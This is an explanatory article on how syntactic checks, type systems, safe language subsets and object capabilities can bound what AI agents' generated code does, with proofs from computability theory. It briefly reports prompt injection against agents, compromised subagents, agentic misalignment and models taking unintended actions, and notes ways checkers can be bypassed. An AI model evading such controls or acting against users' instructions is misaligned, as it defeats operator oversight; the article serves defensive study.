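# How far syntactic restrictions can guarantee safe behaviour of AI-generated actions

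## Syntactic restrictions and the guarantees asked of them

A syntactic restriction is a rule that accepts or rejects a program by its form, without running it. A compiler applies such a rule when it refuses to build a program with a type error, and so does a filter that blocks every command containing the word "delete". Programmers have used both for decades. These rules are now also applied to AI agents, meaning AI models that act on files, networks or services. Agents increasingly act by writing code or commands that a machine then runs, and their operators want to know before the run that the code will stay within bounds. Programming language researchers have long studied how much a check on form can establish about behaviour, and many of the answers used in the agent systems of 2026 come from that field.

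### How an agent's action becomes a program

A language model produces text, which becomes an action only when other software treats some of it as an instruction. In a tool call, the model writes a function's name and arguments, usually in JSON (a plain-text format for structured data), and the surrounding software calls the function. An agent with shell access writes terminal commands. Other agents write whole programs in Python or Haskell, with loops, conditions and library calls, and an interpreter runs them. A tool call is also a program, though a very short one in a very small language, so the same questions apply to all three.

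More expressive forms are harder to control. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) shows this trade-off with an agent that compiles bibliographies whose entries must all come from DBLP, a database of computer-science publications. If the agent has only fixed tools, the operator can supply one that fetches an entry and writes it to the file in a single step, so the agent cannot write an invented entry. But it also cannot compute over the results, so the model has to read the entries one by one to find the earliest. An agent with an interpreter can find the earliest in a few lines of code, but the same code can also write a made-up entry with the standard library's file function.

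Operators need to check a model's actions because they cannot rely on the model completely. Models make mistakes, and they are open to prompt injection, in which the agent treats text in its input, such as a web page or an email, as an instruction. A model may also pursue a motivation of its own against the user's instructions, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls agentic misalignment. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, with minimal real-world impact in the cases found by then.

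Zhou and colleagues ran four recent models against the 105 pairings of task and attack in one part of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The models resisted every attack with no policy in force. But these were known attacks, and the researchers note that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5. They therefore also simulated the worst case, in which an injection has already compromised a subagent and the subagent carries out the attacker's instructions directly. With no policy in force, 16% to 42% of the injections then succeeded, depending on the model. An operator who wants protection in that case needs a guarantee that holds no matter what the model writes or why.

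### Kinds of restriction

The operator cares about semantic properties, which describe what a program does when it runs. "Deletes no file" is a semantic property, whereas "does not contain the word *delete*" is a property of the program's text. A program can delete files without containing the word, or contain the word without deleting any files. Restrictions differ in how much of a program's structure they use to reduce this mismatch.

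The weakest restrictions are text patterns, which compare the characters of a command with a list of forbidden or permitted strings. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses such patterns in its permission rules for shell commands, alongside requests for user approval and an operating-system sandbox. Patterns are easy to apply and work for any language, but they treat a word that triggers an action the same as a word in a comment or a quoted sentence.

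A grammar or schema describes the complete set of permitted outputs. A JSON schema for a tool call might require a text field named "path". *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) distinguishes a schema, which restricts how an answer may be written, from a list of ten permitted tool names, which restricts which answers are possible. The distinction matters for safety because an agent whose every output must name one of the ten tools cannot call any other.

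For general-purpose code, a checker (the program that applies the restriction and accepts or rejects code) can parse the text into a syntax tree and search the tree for constructs the operator has banned. Typical examples are imports of a networking library and any function that runs a string as code. The rest of the language is a safe subset, provided its designer has removed the right constructs. A syntax tree distinguishes a call from a comment, which a text pattern cannot do reliably, but the search still identifies constructs largely by name.

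Type systems, which use the most structure, assign a type to every expression and require each use to fit. In most languages the types describe data, such as numbers or text. In a pure language such as Haskell they also record effects. A function that touches files or the network has a type marked IO, and so does any program that performs such an action anywhere. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a calculator agent whose operator requires a program of type Int, an integer. If a hostile user asks the calculator to delete the server's files before computing a factorial, and the model writes a program to do so, the type-checker rejects it because the deletion gives it an IO type instead of Int.

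Compiler writers often use "syntax" to mean only grammar, as Mündler, He and colleagues do in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025). Types also count as syntactic here, because a type-checker uses only the program's text and the declared types of the functions it mentions, and doesn't run anything. Haskell's type-checker rejects a program that adds a number to a piece of text, even if that line can never run. It also gives the same result if a programmer replaces a function that sorts a list with one of the same type that reverses it, although the program then behaves differently.

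### Restricting the text as the model writes it

A restriction can act during generation as well as after it. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary and drawing one. Constrained decoding adds a test to each draw. If the text so far plus the new token can still grow into a permitted output, the token stays; otherwise the software sets its probability to zero and draws again. In symbols, if L is the set of permitted outputs, the partial text s must remain in the prefix language

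Lᵖ = { s : there is some s′ such that s followed by s′ is in L }.

The text starts in Lᵖ and stays in Lᵖ at every step. The software lets the model stop only when the whole text is in L, so every output that the model finishes is in L.

Types are harder to enforce than grammar, because the software must work out whether a half-written expression can still reach the type its position requires. Mündler and colleagues solved this problem for a large part of TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript. In their example, a model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` takes text. The grammar allows the model to continue with `, 10)`. The type rules forbid that but allow `.toString()`, which converts the number into text. Across the six open models they tested, about 94% of compilation errors were type errors. On HumanEval, a benchmark of small programming tasks, the type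 constraint removed about three quarters of the compilation errors in newly written functions, while perfect enforcement of grammar would have removed 9%. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% in relative terms, because most of the failing programs already compiled without the constraint.

Even that gain is disputed. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) retested the method on the same six models and found that the constraint usually lowered the pass rate. The strongest model's rate on HumanEval fell from 82.3% to 72.3% at the least random setting. Different procedures probably explain much of the conflict. Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without the constraint and applied it only to the others, to imitate a checker that covers all of TypeScript. Biagiola and colleagues applied the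 existing checker from the first token, and that checker doesn't support some ordinary features, such as calling a function defined later in the program. In one task, the model was about to call `isPalindrome`, which it would normally have defined later. The checker blocked the name, so the model used the existing function `isNaN` instead, and the finished program passed type checking but was incorrect.

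Tool calls show the same gap between form and content. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, used a schema to raise five small models to 100% valid output. One task called for a web search and an email. The smallest model wrote only the search, which the schema permitted, and another wrote both calls with an email whose body read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." In *The Constraint Tax* (2026), also on small models, validity rose from 61.5% to 100% while answer accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) attributes such losses to the prompt's demand for a format rather than to the decoding itself. Whichever is responsible, the method guarantees only the form of a call, so a valid call can still overwrite the wrong file.

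A safety guarantee depends on which programs can reach the machine and what each of them can do there. It therefore makes little difference to the guarantee whether software steers the model away from forbidden programs or discards them afterwards.

### The guarantee in four parts

The guarantee that an operator wants from a syntactic restriction has this form:

> For every program p that checker C accepts, every run of p on trusted base B in environment E satisfies policy P.

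The checker C must examine exactly the text that will run. If a later component edits the text, or if C and the interpreter parse it differently, the guarantee does not apply to the program that runs.

B, the trusted base, is the compiler, the libraries, the runtime and whatever else must be correct for the guarantee to hold. When C accepts a program because it calls only approved functions, C has not established what those functions do, so they must be trusted as part of B.

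E is everything around the run that B does not control, including the files that exist, the other processes on the machine, the network, and the permissions the operating system has granted. A guarantee normally covers a class of environments, such as those in which no other process alters the agent's folder during the run.

The policy, P, states what a program may and may not do. It has to be written in terms of events that B can define, such as opening a file or contacting a server. An accepted program may still cause any harm that P leaves out, even if C, B and E have no faults.

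Because the guarantee covers every program, it does not depend on the model's intentions. Zhou and colleagues make this precise. They define a trace as the sequence of a program's tool calls that have observable side effects, and they say a type enforces P when the traces of every program of that type satisfy P. (Their P applies to the whole set of traces a program can produce, so it can also compare one run with another.) They then add the language model as an oracle, an arbitrary computable function that returns some program for each prompt. They prove that the type system still enforces every property it enforced before, as long as each generated program passes the type-checker before it runs. The proof assumes nothing about the oracle's competence or honesty, so it holds even if an attacker writes the programs.

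A checker is sound, for a given B, E and P, if it never accepts a program that can violate P. Even a checker that rejects every program is sound, so in practice it also matters how many harmless programs a checker rejects. A sound checker that rejects any harmless program is called conservative. Some harmless programs must be rejected when the policy is about behaviour in a general-purpose language, because Rice's theorem shows that such policies are undecidable.

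A constraining checker can reject many valid programs. Biagiola and colleagues tested one on 4,231 programs that a single small model had written without constraints and that the TypeScript compiler had accepted. The checker rejected 982 of them (23%), even though the only policy was that programs should compile. They still advise designers who must choose between soundness and completeness (accepting every valid program) to put soundness first, because an unsound checker loses the guarantee it was built to provide.

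Zhou and colleagues take a similar view of security policies, and describe sound defences with many false alarms as useful "conservative filters". In their worst-case test, enforcement stopped all 735 injections against Claude Opus 4.7, and the number of completed tasks fell from 523 to 351. Checking form does not account for all of that fall, because the library behind these policies makes its decisions while the program runs, and the policies themselves ruled out some steps that legitimate tasks needed. A count of failed tasks does not distinguish the effect of a conservative checker, which rejects programs that obey P, from that of an over-strict P, which forbids things the user wanted.

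### One folder, one report

Suppose an agent is asked to summarise a folder of invoices. The policy P allows it to read the files in that folder and write one report file. P forbids every other effect, including other reads and writes, network access and starting other programs. Three restrictions might be used to enforce P.

A rule against certain words rejects any program that contains, for example, "delete", "send" or "http". The rule is sound only if every program capable of a forbidden effect contains a word on the list. The operator would need a complete inventory of the ways to access a file or a network through the language, its libraries and every program it can start, and any program using one of those ways would have to contain its name. General-purpose languages satisfy neither condition. Their programs can compute names at run time and can pass text to a second interpreter. Zhou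 and colleagues note that a matcher of shell commands cannot examine what that interpreter does. The rule also cannot express P properly, because permitted and forbidden programs both read and write files and differ only in which ones. It also rejects harmless programs, such as one that copies the sentence "please delete my old address" from an invoice into the report.

A rule can instead allow only arithmetic, text handling and two functions, `read_file` and `write_file`. The checker refuses everything else, so the agent cannot use a function that the operator forgot about. This works only if every call appears in the text under its own name, with no calls through variables or implicit calls by the language, and if the two names keep the meanings they had when the operator approved them. The program must also use the right file paths, which the rule cannot ensure as it stands, because `read_file`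 accepts any path and the path may not be known until the program runs. The operator can fix this by offering narrower functions, `read_input` and `write_report`, with the folder and the report file built in. The checker's task stays the same, but the part of P that concerns locations moves into B, where somebody has to implement it correctly.

With types, the operator defines a new kind of effect, called `ReportIO`, which only `read_input` and `write_report` can produce, and requires a program of that type. The standard file and network functions have the type `IO` and do not fit. Types improve on the list of two names because a type stays with a function wherever it goes. A program can store a file function in a variable, rename it or pass it to another function, and the type-checker will still reject any attempt to run it within `ReportIO`. Zhou and colleagues built an effect type on this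 pattern, `RIO`, which confines reads and writes to authorised directories. Programs in `RIO` identify files by values of type `Path`. They cannot make a `Path` from a string and can only derive one from a `Path` they already hold, so a `Path` works as a capability, an unforgeable reference that also grants the right to use what it refers to.

The typed version also rests on assumptions. The language must offer no way around its types. Standard Haskell offers some, but a restricted mode called Safe Haskell excludes them. The library must hide the means of constructing a `ReportIO` action, or a program could wrap an ordinary IO action so that it type-checks as a permitted one. The type-checker and compiler must be correct. The two functions must also be correct, including in how they handle symbolic links, which the types don't check. A file in the invoice folder may be such a link, an entry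 that points to a file somewhere else. RIO follows each link at run time and refuses any that leads outside the authorised directory. This check assumes that E contains no other process that redirects a link between the check and the read.

All three rules would accept a program that reads every invoice and reports the wrong total. P specifies which files the agent may touch but does not require the report to be correct.

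## What Rice's theorem rules out and what it allows

The main theorem of Rice's *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953) implies that a sound checker for a general-purpose language must reject some harmless programs. It does not rule out every checker that could guarantee safe actions, though writers on AI safety sometimes cite it as doing so. That much stronger claim depends on premises that an operator can give up.

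### The theorem

A program that takes a number and returns a number computes a partial function, "partial" because the program may run for ever on some inputs and return nothing. Give every program a number, and let φₙ be the function that program n computes. In its modern form, Rice's theorem reads:

> Let F be a set of some, but not all, computable partial functions. Then no algorithm can decide, for every n, whether φₙ is in F.

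To decide a property, the algorithm must stop for every n with a correct yes or no. Rice worked with the sets of numbers that programs can list, rather than with functions, and concluded that "there exists no effective general method" for telling from a program whether its set has a given property. The paper includes a qualification that later arguments tend to omit: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

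Rice's theorem covers only properties of the function a program computes, so a checker can still decide properties of the program's text, such as its length. The theorem does not directly cover effects such as sending a file, because two programs can compute the same function while only one sends a file. However, the same proof can be adapted to effects.

### Why no algorithm decides "never sends a file"

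The halting problem is to determine, for a program M and an input x, whether M eventually stops when it runs on x. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm does this correctly for every M and x. Now suppose that an algorithm D could decide, for any program, whether that program never sends a file. Given M and x, one could write a program T with two steps:

1. Simulate M on x, in memory only.
2. Send the file.

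The simulation only changes numbers in T's memory, so it cannot send anything. T therefore sends the file if and only if M halts on x, and D's answer about T would show whether M halts. By assumption, D always answers, even when M runs forever. Building T and running D on it would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so D cannot exist.

Violations are easier to confirm than compliance. If a program sends the file, simulating it on more and more inputs for more and more steps will eventually reveal this. No procedure can confirm compliance for every program that never sends the file. If one existed, an operator could run both procedures side by side to decide whether any given program sends the file, which is undecidable. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) attributes this asymmetry to the Rice–Shapiro theorem, a refinement of Rice's result, and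 extends it from computed functions to observable behaviour.

### The premises of the argument against checkers

Applied to an agent's code, the argument has four premises:

1. The checker may receive any program in a general-purpose language.
2. The checker always answers.
3. The checker is right about every program, harmless or harmful.
4. The policy concerns behaviour, and some programs obey it while others do not.

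No checker satisfies all four premises. But an operator wants a guarantee only about accepted programs, which requires only half of the third premise: the checker must never accept a harmful program. The conclusion that no checker can guarantee safe actions would follow only if the operator also required the checker to accept every harmless program.

The operator can also give up the first premise by restricting the language. If programs contain no loops and read a fixed number of bits, L, a checker can run each program on all 2ᴸ inputs and see whether it ever sends a file. This gives an exact answer, but for large L no computer could finish the work.

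Guaranteed termination does not by itself make a program's behaviour decidable if inputs can be of any size. Suppose a program reads a number n, simulates M on x for n steps, and sends the file if M has halted by then. The program stops on every input, and it never sends the file if M runs for ever, but does send it for any large enough n if M halts. A checker that could decide "never sends" for programs like this one would therefore again solve the halting problem. Rice ends his paper with a similar result, that the theorem still holds when restricted to functions that are defined for every input, and even to the primitive recursive functions, which programs can compute using only loops whose length is fixed before they start.

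A restricted language is more useful when it leaves out the forbidden effect. Leaving it out does not reduce what the language can compute. If no program in the language can send a file, then "never sends a file" is true of all of them and there is nothing to decide. The calculator agent that Zhou and colleagues describe, whose programs must have the type Int, works this way. Such a program may loop forever, and no algorithm can tell in general whether it will, but it cannot delete a file as long as the trusted base is correct.

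If we give up the second premise, the checker may run for ever. For a program with one fixed input, it could simulate the run, reject the program if it tries to send the file, and accept it if it stops without sending. Every answer would be correct, but the checker would never give one for a harmless program that runs for ever. An operator cannot wait indefinitely, and if programs still undecided at a time limit are rejected, the checker becomes a conservative one.

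The operator can instead require the program's author to supply a proof that the program obeys the policy, as in proof-carrying code. The author has to find the proof, and the checker only has to verify its steps, a process that always ends. The checker rejects any harmless program that arrives without a proof, including some for which no proof exists. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a version of this limit from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Beyond some level of complexity, any fixed sound verifier fails to certify some compliant instances. The paper recommends proofs for individual instances rather than a universal verifier, which suits an operator who only has to approve one program at a time.

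### A harmless program that the checker must reject

Take any checker C that is sound for "never sends a file" and always answers. If C also accepted every harmless program, it would decide the property, and the proof above rules that out. So C rejects at least one harmless program, and one can construct an example. Let Q be this program:

1. Run C on the text of Q itself.
2. If C accepts, send the file. If C rejects, stop.

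A program can reconstruct its own text, using the same trick that lets some programs print themselves. If C accepted Q, Q would send the file and C would not be sound. So C rejects Q, and Q stops without sending anything. The designer can add Q to a list of exceptions, and the improved checker is still sound, but the same recipe produces a new program that the improved checker rejects. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) uses an adversary of this kind to show that no program can verify every AI model.

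Q is contrived, but the same problem arises in ordinary arithmetic. A program could search for positive whole numbers with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ and n greater than 2, and send the file if it finds any. Fermat's Last Theorem implies that it never will, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove the theorem. A sound checker that accepts this program must establish the theorem, or at least recognise it. A checker can avoid the mathematics by rejecting every program that contains a call to `send_file`, but it then rejects this one even though it never sends the file.

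### Rejecting a program without losing its behaviour

The user loses very little from that mistake. From the outside, the Fermat search behaves exactly like an empty loop that runs forever, which a checker that bans `send_file` accepts. Q behaves like a program that runs for a while and stops.

For this policy the same holds for all harmless programs. Take any program and replace each call to `send_file` with an instruction to stop. If the original never sends a file, it never reaches those calls, and the new version does everything that the original did. If the original would have sent one, the new version stops just before. Either way the new program contains no call to `send_file`, and the simple checker accepts it. The checker rejects infinitely many harmless programs, yet for every one of them it accepts another with the same behaviour. (As with any rule based on names, this assumes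 that no call is hidden.)

Rice's theorem is therefore a poor measure of how much behaviour a restriction rules out, because it concerns classifying programs, while users care about what programs do. Biagiola and colleagues' figure of 23% of valid programs rejected is a poor measure for the same reason. A rejected program may have an accepted equivalent, but someone still has to find it. In the same paper's `isPalindrome` example, the model could have defined the function first but did not.

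The replacement trick works only for some policies. It works for "never sends a file" because a violation is a single event that a program can stop before reaching. The same property makes a policy suitable for monitoring during the run. The trick fails for the policy "every program must eventually stop", because a checker that accepts only programs that stop on every input excludes some harmless behaviours altogether. One can list the accepted programs as p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, and write a new program that takes n, runs pₙ on n and adds one to the result. The new program always stops, but it differs from each pₙ on input n, so no accepted program behaves like it.

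### When programs can pass on their rights

Besides what a single program does, an operator may need to know who could end up with a given access right after many programs have run. For instance, an operator may need to know whether an agent that is allowed to share files could ever give an outsider permission to read the payroll. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) showed that this question is also undecidable in general.

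Their model is a table with a row for every subject, such as a running process, and a column for every object, such as a file. Each cell holds the rights that the subject has over the object. Commands change the table. A command may test whether certain rights are present before it performs a fixed list of steps that add or remove rights, or create or destroy subjects and objects. In one example, a process named Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and gives another process, Joe, the right to execute Code and read Data. A right leaks if a command adds it to a cell that did not already contain it. Leaks are often intended, so the useful test is to leave trusted subjects like Sam out of the table and see whether the right can still spread.

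The result is surprising because the commands contain no loops, branches or procedure calls. Harrison and colleagues proved it by making the table imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next. Each subject also holds a right over itself that represents the symbol in its cell. The subject for the cell being read holds another right over itself, which represents the machine's current state. A command carries out one move by testing and rewriting these rights. When the machine reaches new tape, the command creates a new subject. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks only if the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine does.

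The same paper identifies cases where the question is decidable. An algorithm exists if every command performs only one step, but this excludes even a simple model of Unix, where creating a file takes two steps (making the file and recording its owner). In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found an error in the proof of how hard this case is, which wrongly assumed that such systems are monotonic. Safety is also decidable without commands that create subjects or objects, but it is complete for polynomial space (PSPACE), and computer scientists believe that such problems take exponential time in the worst case. According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a computer security textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in the same year as the Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman paper for which the time to decide security grows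 only in proportion to the system's size.

Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result "should not dampen the spirits of those working on operating systems verification", who have to consider restricted or individual cases. They compared the situation to ambiguity in programming-language grammars. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but a conservative test called LR(k) proves many grammars unambiguous and leaves the rest unsettled. Most programming languages have grammars that pass this test.

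Agents are similar in that their simple steps add up to unrestricted computation. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that safety becomes undecidable when a fixed language model is coupled to a general computer. If context, values and running time are bounded, safety is decidable but PSPACE-complete, the same complexity Harrison and colleagues found for systems without creation. Franco and Gershenson conclude from the undecidability result that blacklists, whitelists and certifications "can only lead to imperfect safety solutions". This is a serious objection to blacklists, because no algorithm can recognise every program equivalent to a dangerous one. A whitelist can still be sound, and its only imperfection is that it excludes some harmless programs.

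They also prove that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. One agent might be allowed to copy private files into a shared folder, and another to publish whatever the folder contains. An operator who checks each agent's programs only against that agent's policy will miss this, so a policy has to cover the agents in combination.

### Can computability theory show that AI is uncontainable?

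Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) give the best-known application of these ideas to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They model a superintelligence as a program that takes the state of the world as its input and can imitate any Turing machine. Their proof uses the construction given above with a different second step. A program, HaltHarm, runs a machine T on an input I and then performs an operation that harms people. An algorithm that could always decide whether HaltHarm is harmful could also decide whether T halts on I, so no algorithm can decide harm for every program and input. They conclude that containment is incomputable.

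The theorem is correct, but the conclusion depends on the paper's definition of containment. Under that definition, a machine is containable if a control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". The strategy must therefore permit every harmless run. A controller that blocked every harmful run and a few harmless ones would protect everybody but fail the definition. The proof does not rule out such a controller, so it does not support the paper's title or the title of the Max Planck Society's public announcement of the result, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

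Rice's theorem also does not support the claim by Alfonseca and colleagues that in practice there will always be an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. The theorem shows that any checker which always answers is wrong about some program, but all of its errors can be false alarms. The theorem also cannot establish an error rate, which would depend on how often each program turns up.

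They also reject restricting the programs, arguing that restricted classes "cannot be useful" for containing superintelligence because such a machine needs a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation), powerful sensors and the whole world as input. No theorem in the paper supports this judgement about usefulness, and the calculator example shows that a language can lose an effect while keeping its full computing power. Their proof also assumes that the machine's language contains HarmHumans as an explicit operation, which a safe subset would leave out. Their case is stronger if the policy forbids harm itself. Sending a file is an operation that a library defines, so a language can omit it, but a program might harm people through outputs that every rule on its form allows.

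The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied the following month in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while people routinely verify particular ones, including operating systems. It also argued that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. Both points are right as replies to the theorem, but they help less with the agents of 2026, many of which exist to write and run new code. The checker has to judge each new program the model writes, possibly under an attacker's influence. No engineer has studied that program in advance, so the operator has to rely on conservative rejection.

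Melo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can verify arbitrary AI models, and propose building models from parts that have proven properties. This is a valid answer to the theorem because it gives up the first premise. They also recommend that every AI system be guaranteed to halt, arguing that this makes its other properties decidable. That is true for a neural network with a fixed number L of input bits, though they acknowledge that checking all 2ᴸ inputs is intractable. Rice's closing result on always-defined functions shows that the claim is false when input length is unlimited. Halting is also unnecessary for enforcing many policies. For example, an agent that has no way to send files will comply with a ban on sending them even if it never halts.

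Their more practical proposal is a filter that checks each output and replaces any that fails with a harmless dummy output. This guarantees that outputs meet the standard being checked, provided somebody can write the check as a program, but the filter works at run time and its guarantee depends little on the decidability of the model behind it. They also warn that a language model that stops after every reply can still run for ever when software calls it in a loop, as agents do, so they suggest a global counter that forces the whole system to stop.

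*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) objects that finiteness helps less than Melo and colleagues suppose. Checking one fixed finite system is decidable but can be intractable, and checking a property across all finite configurations is undecidable, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The paper uses these results to derive a trilemma in which no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. An operator can escape the trilemma by giving up completeness, as designers of type-checkers do.

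Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system will keep a safety property after it next changes itself, and infers that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. That follows only if the system can change itself without restriction. Gumbau Mezquita accepts, when discussing shielding, in which a rigid monitor surrounds the agent, that the theorem need not apply when the system can make only certain permitted changes. The guarantee that Zhou and colleagues prove relies on such a restriction. It holds however the model changes, as long as the agent cannot alter the type-checker or the rest of the trusted base.

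## Capability-safe language subsets

A language that leaves out an effect suits an agent that never needs that effect, but the invoice agent must write one report and no other file. Object-capability languages handle such cases by keeping the effect and controlling which code can cause it. Code can use a resource only through a reference that another part of the program supplies. An operator can therefore keep a file from the agent by not passing in a reference to it.

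### References that carry the right to use them

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) introduces the idea with two Unix commands that both copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell passes two names to the program `cp`, which opens the files itself. `cp` therefore needs the power to open any file the user might name, and it has that power simply because it runs in the user's account. This ambient authority exposes a program to the confused deputy problem, in which the program uses its own authority on a resource that its caller named but may not use. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes `cat` the open file descriptors, so `cat` could make the copy even if the operating system gave it access to nothing else.

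Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT described a system on this principle in 1966, for computers that ran many users' programs at once. Each computation had a list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a segment of memory, and specified the permitted actions, such as reading or writing. Programs referred to an entry by its position and could change the list only through the supervisor (the core of the operating system), so they could not forge a capability. *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter by Henry Levy, lists the supervisor's operations. One lets a process copy a capability to a process it has created, with whatever rights it chooses, and another lets it take the capability back.

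Mark Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), sets out the same model for programming languages. An object combines code with state, and its state is a collection of references to other objects. Objects affect each other only by sending messages along references, and a message can contain references. A capability is a reference to anything other than plain data. Miller excludes data because anyone who can work out a number or a piece of text can have it. A file's path is data, so knowing it must not be enough to open the file.

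An object B can come to hold a reference to an object C in only four ways:

- *Initial conditions*: B already held the reference when the system started.
- *Parenthood*: B creates C, and at that moment B has the only reference to it.
- *Endowment*: an object A that holds a reference to C creates B with that reference built in.
- *Introduction*: A holds references to both B and C, and sends B a message that contains the reference to C.

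If two groups of objects have no references between them, they can never become connected, because no object can introduce them. Miller calls this "only connectivity begets connectivity". Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's undecidability result does not hold for every set of rules, and Miller cites at least three protection systems for which researchers have proved that the spread of rights is decidable.

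### Permission and authority

A program's permissions cover what it can do directly with the references it holds, while its authority also includes what it can bring about through other programs. For example, if program A has permission to write to the system's password file and copies into it any text that program B sends, then B has the authority to write to the file without having permission.

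An operator cares about authority, which is harder to calculate. Miller compares three sets of possible accesses. EA contains every access that will eventually be possible, direct or indirect. It depends on the behaviour of all the programs involved, so nobody can compute it in practice. TA is a bound drawn from the graph of references alone, on the assumption that every object does whatever its references allow. BA is a bound that also uses what the analyst knows about the code of some of the objects. The three are related as follows:

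EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA.

An access missing from either TA or BA cannot happen, but one that is included may or may not happen. Both bounds are therefore conservative, like a sound checker, and BA gives fewer false alarms. A list of current permissions cannot rule out an access in this way, because it omits indirect access like B's.

### A reference graph for the invoice agent

Suppose an operator has set up the invoice task with these objects:

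| Object | Role | References it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Main | the operator's program | Agent, Reader, Writer, Notifier, Payroll |
| Agent | the program the model wrote | Reader, Writer |
| Reader | reads invoices | Invoices |
| Writer | writes the report | Report |
| Notifier | emails the report to the accounts department | Report, Mailer |
| Mailer | sends email to any address | Network |
| Invoices, Report, Payroll, Network | files and devices | none |

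To find what Agent can reach, start with Agent and keep adding whatever the objects found so far hold references to. The first round adds Reader and Writer. The second adds Invoices and Report, and the third adds nothing. The reachable set is

{Agent, Reader, Writer, Invoices, Report}.

Payroll and Network are not in it, so no program that the model writes in Agent's place can access them. The calculation is valid as long as Main only waits for Agent to finish. Main holds references to both Agent and Payroll and could pass one a reference to the other, so the operator has to read Main's code to rule that out.

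Now suppose Main also gives Agent a reference to Notifier, so that Agent can send the report when it is ready. Because of this one reference, the first round also adds Notifier, the second adds Mailer, and the third adds Network. Based on the graph, Agent may now be able to send anything to anyone.

The operator can get a tighter bound by reading Notifier's code. Suppose its only method takes no arguments and emails the current report to a fixed address in the accounts department. Agent then cannot choose the recipient and never obtains Mailer. But Agent controls the report's contents, so it can send the accounts department any text, including the full contents of every invoice. It has this authority without permission to use Mailer or Network. The original policy for this task forbade all network access, so under that policy Main must not pass Notifier to Agent. If Notifier also had a method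 that returned Mailer, Agent could email any address.

### What Joe-E removes from Java

These calculations are correct only if the table lists every connection between the objects, and most languages allow connections that such a table would not show. C++ lets a program turn a number into a reference. Java prevents that, but as Miller and Shapiro point out, it still lets objects interact through variables that belong to no particular object.

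One solution is a new language, such as E, which Miller uses in his thesis. But programmers are reluctant to give up a language they know. In *Joe-E* (2010), Mettler, Wagner and Close therefore define a safe subset of Java, in which each restriction closes a particular leak. Every Joe-E program is a Java program that passes a checker called the verifier. The verifier examines one source file at a time without changing it, and the standard Java compiler then builds the program.

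Native methods have bodies written in another language, such as C. That code can read any memory and forge references, so the verifier rejects any program that defines a native method.

Static fields belong to a class rather than to an individual object, so any code that can name the class can access them. Two components that share no references could pass messages through a static field that either can change. Joe-E therefore requires static fields to be final, meaning that the program cannot reassign them. Their type must also be immutable, because a final field can still hold a list whose contents change. The verifier accepts a class as immutable if all its fields are final and each has a primitive type, such as a number, or another immutable type.

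Java's reflection library lets a program inspect objects, use their fields by name, and switch off the protection on private fields. Mettler and colleagues give the example of a log whose only method appends text. Code that is meant only to append could use reflection to fetch the private text buffer and rewrite old entries. In ordinary Java, a reviewer would have to read the whole application to rule this out. Joe-E blocks reflective access to private fields, so the reviewer needs to read only the log's own class.

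Joe-E also bans custom finalizers, methods that Java runs before it discards an object. Java runs them even on an object whose constructor rejected its input, so a finalizer could store a reference to the invalid object and keep it usable.

Exceptions can leak references to code that the programmer did not intend to have them. Suppose A calls B, and B passes a private capability to C. If C throws an exception that contains the capability and B does not catch it, the exception reaches A, which then has the capability. The leak is not visible in B's code. Joe-E requires every exception to be immutable, so none can contain a capability.

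Joe-E bans `finally` clauses because errors, such as running out of memory, can interrupt an update. Suppose an object is moving money between two accounts, and an error occurs after the money has left one account but before it has been added to the other. A malicious caller can provoke such an error and then exploit the inconsistent balances. Joe-E prevents this by ensuring that no Joe-E code runs after an error. The verifier rejects any `catch` clause that could catch an error. It also rejects `finally`, because Java runs a `finally` block even when an error is ending the program. Programmers can still clean up after ordinary exceptions with a few extra lines of code.

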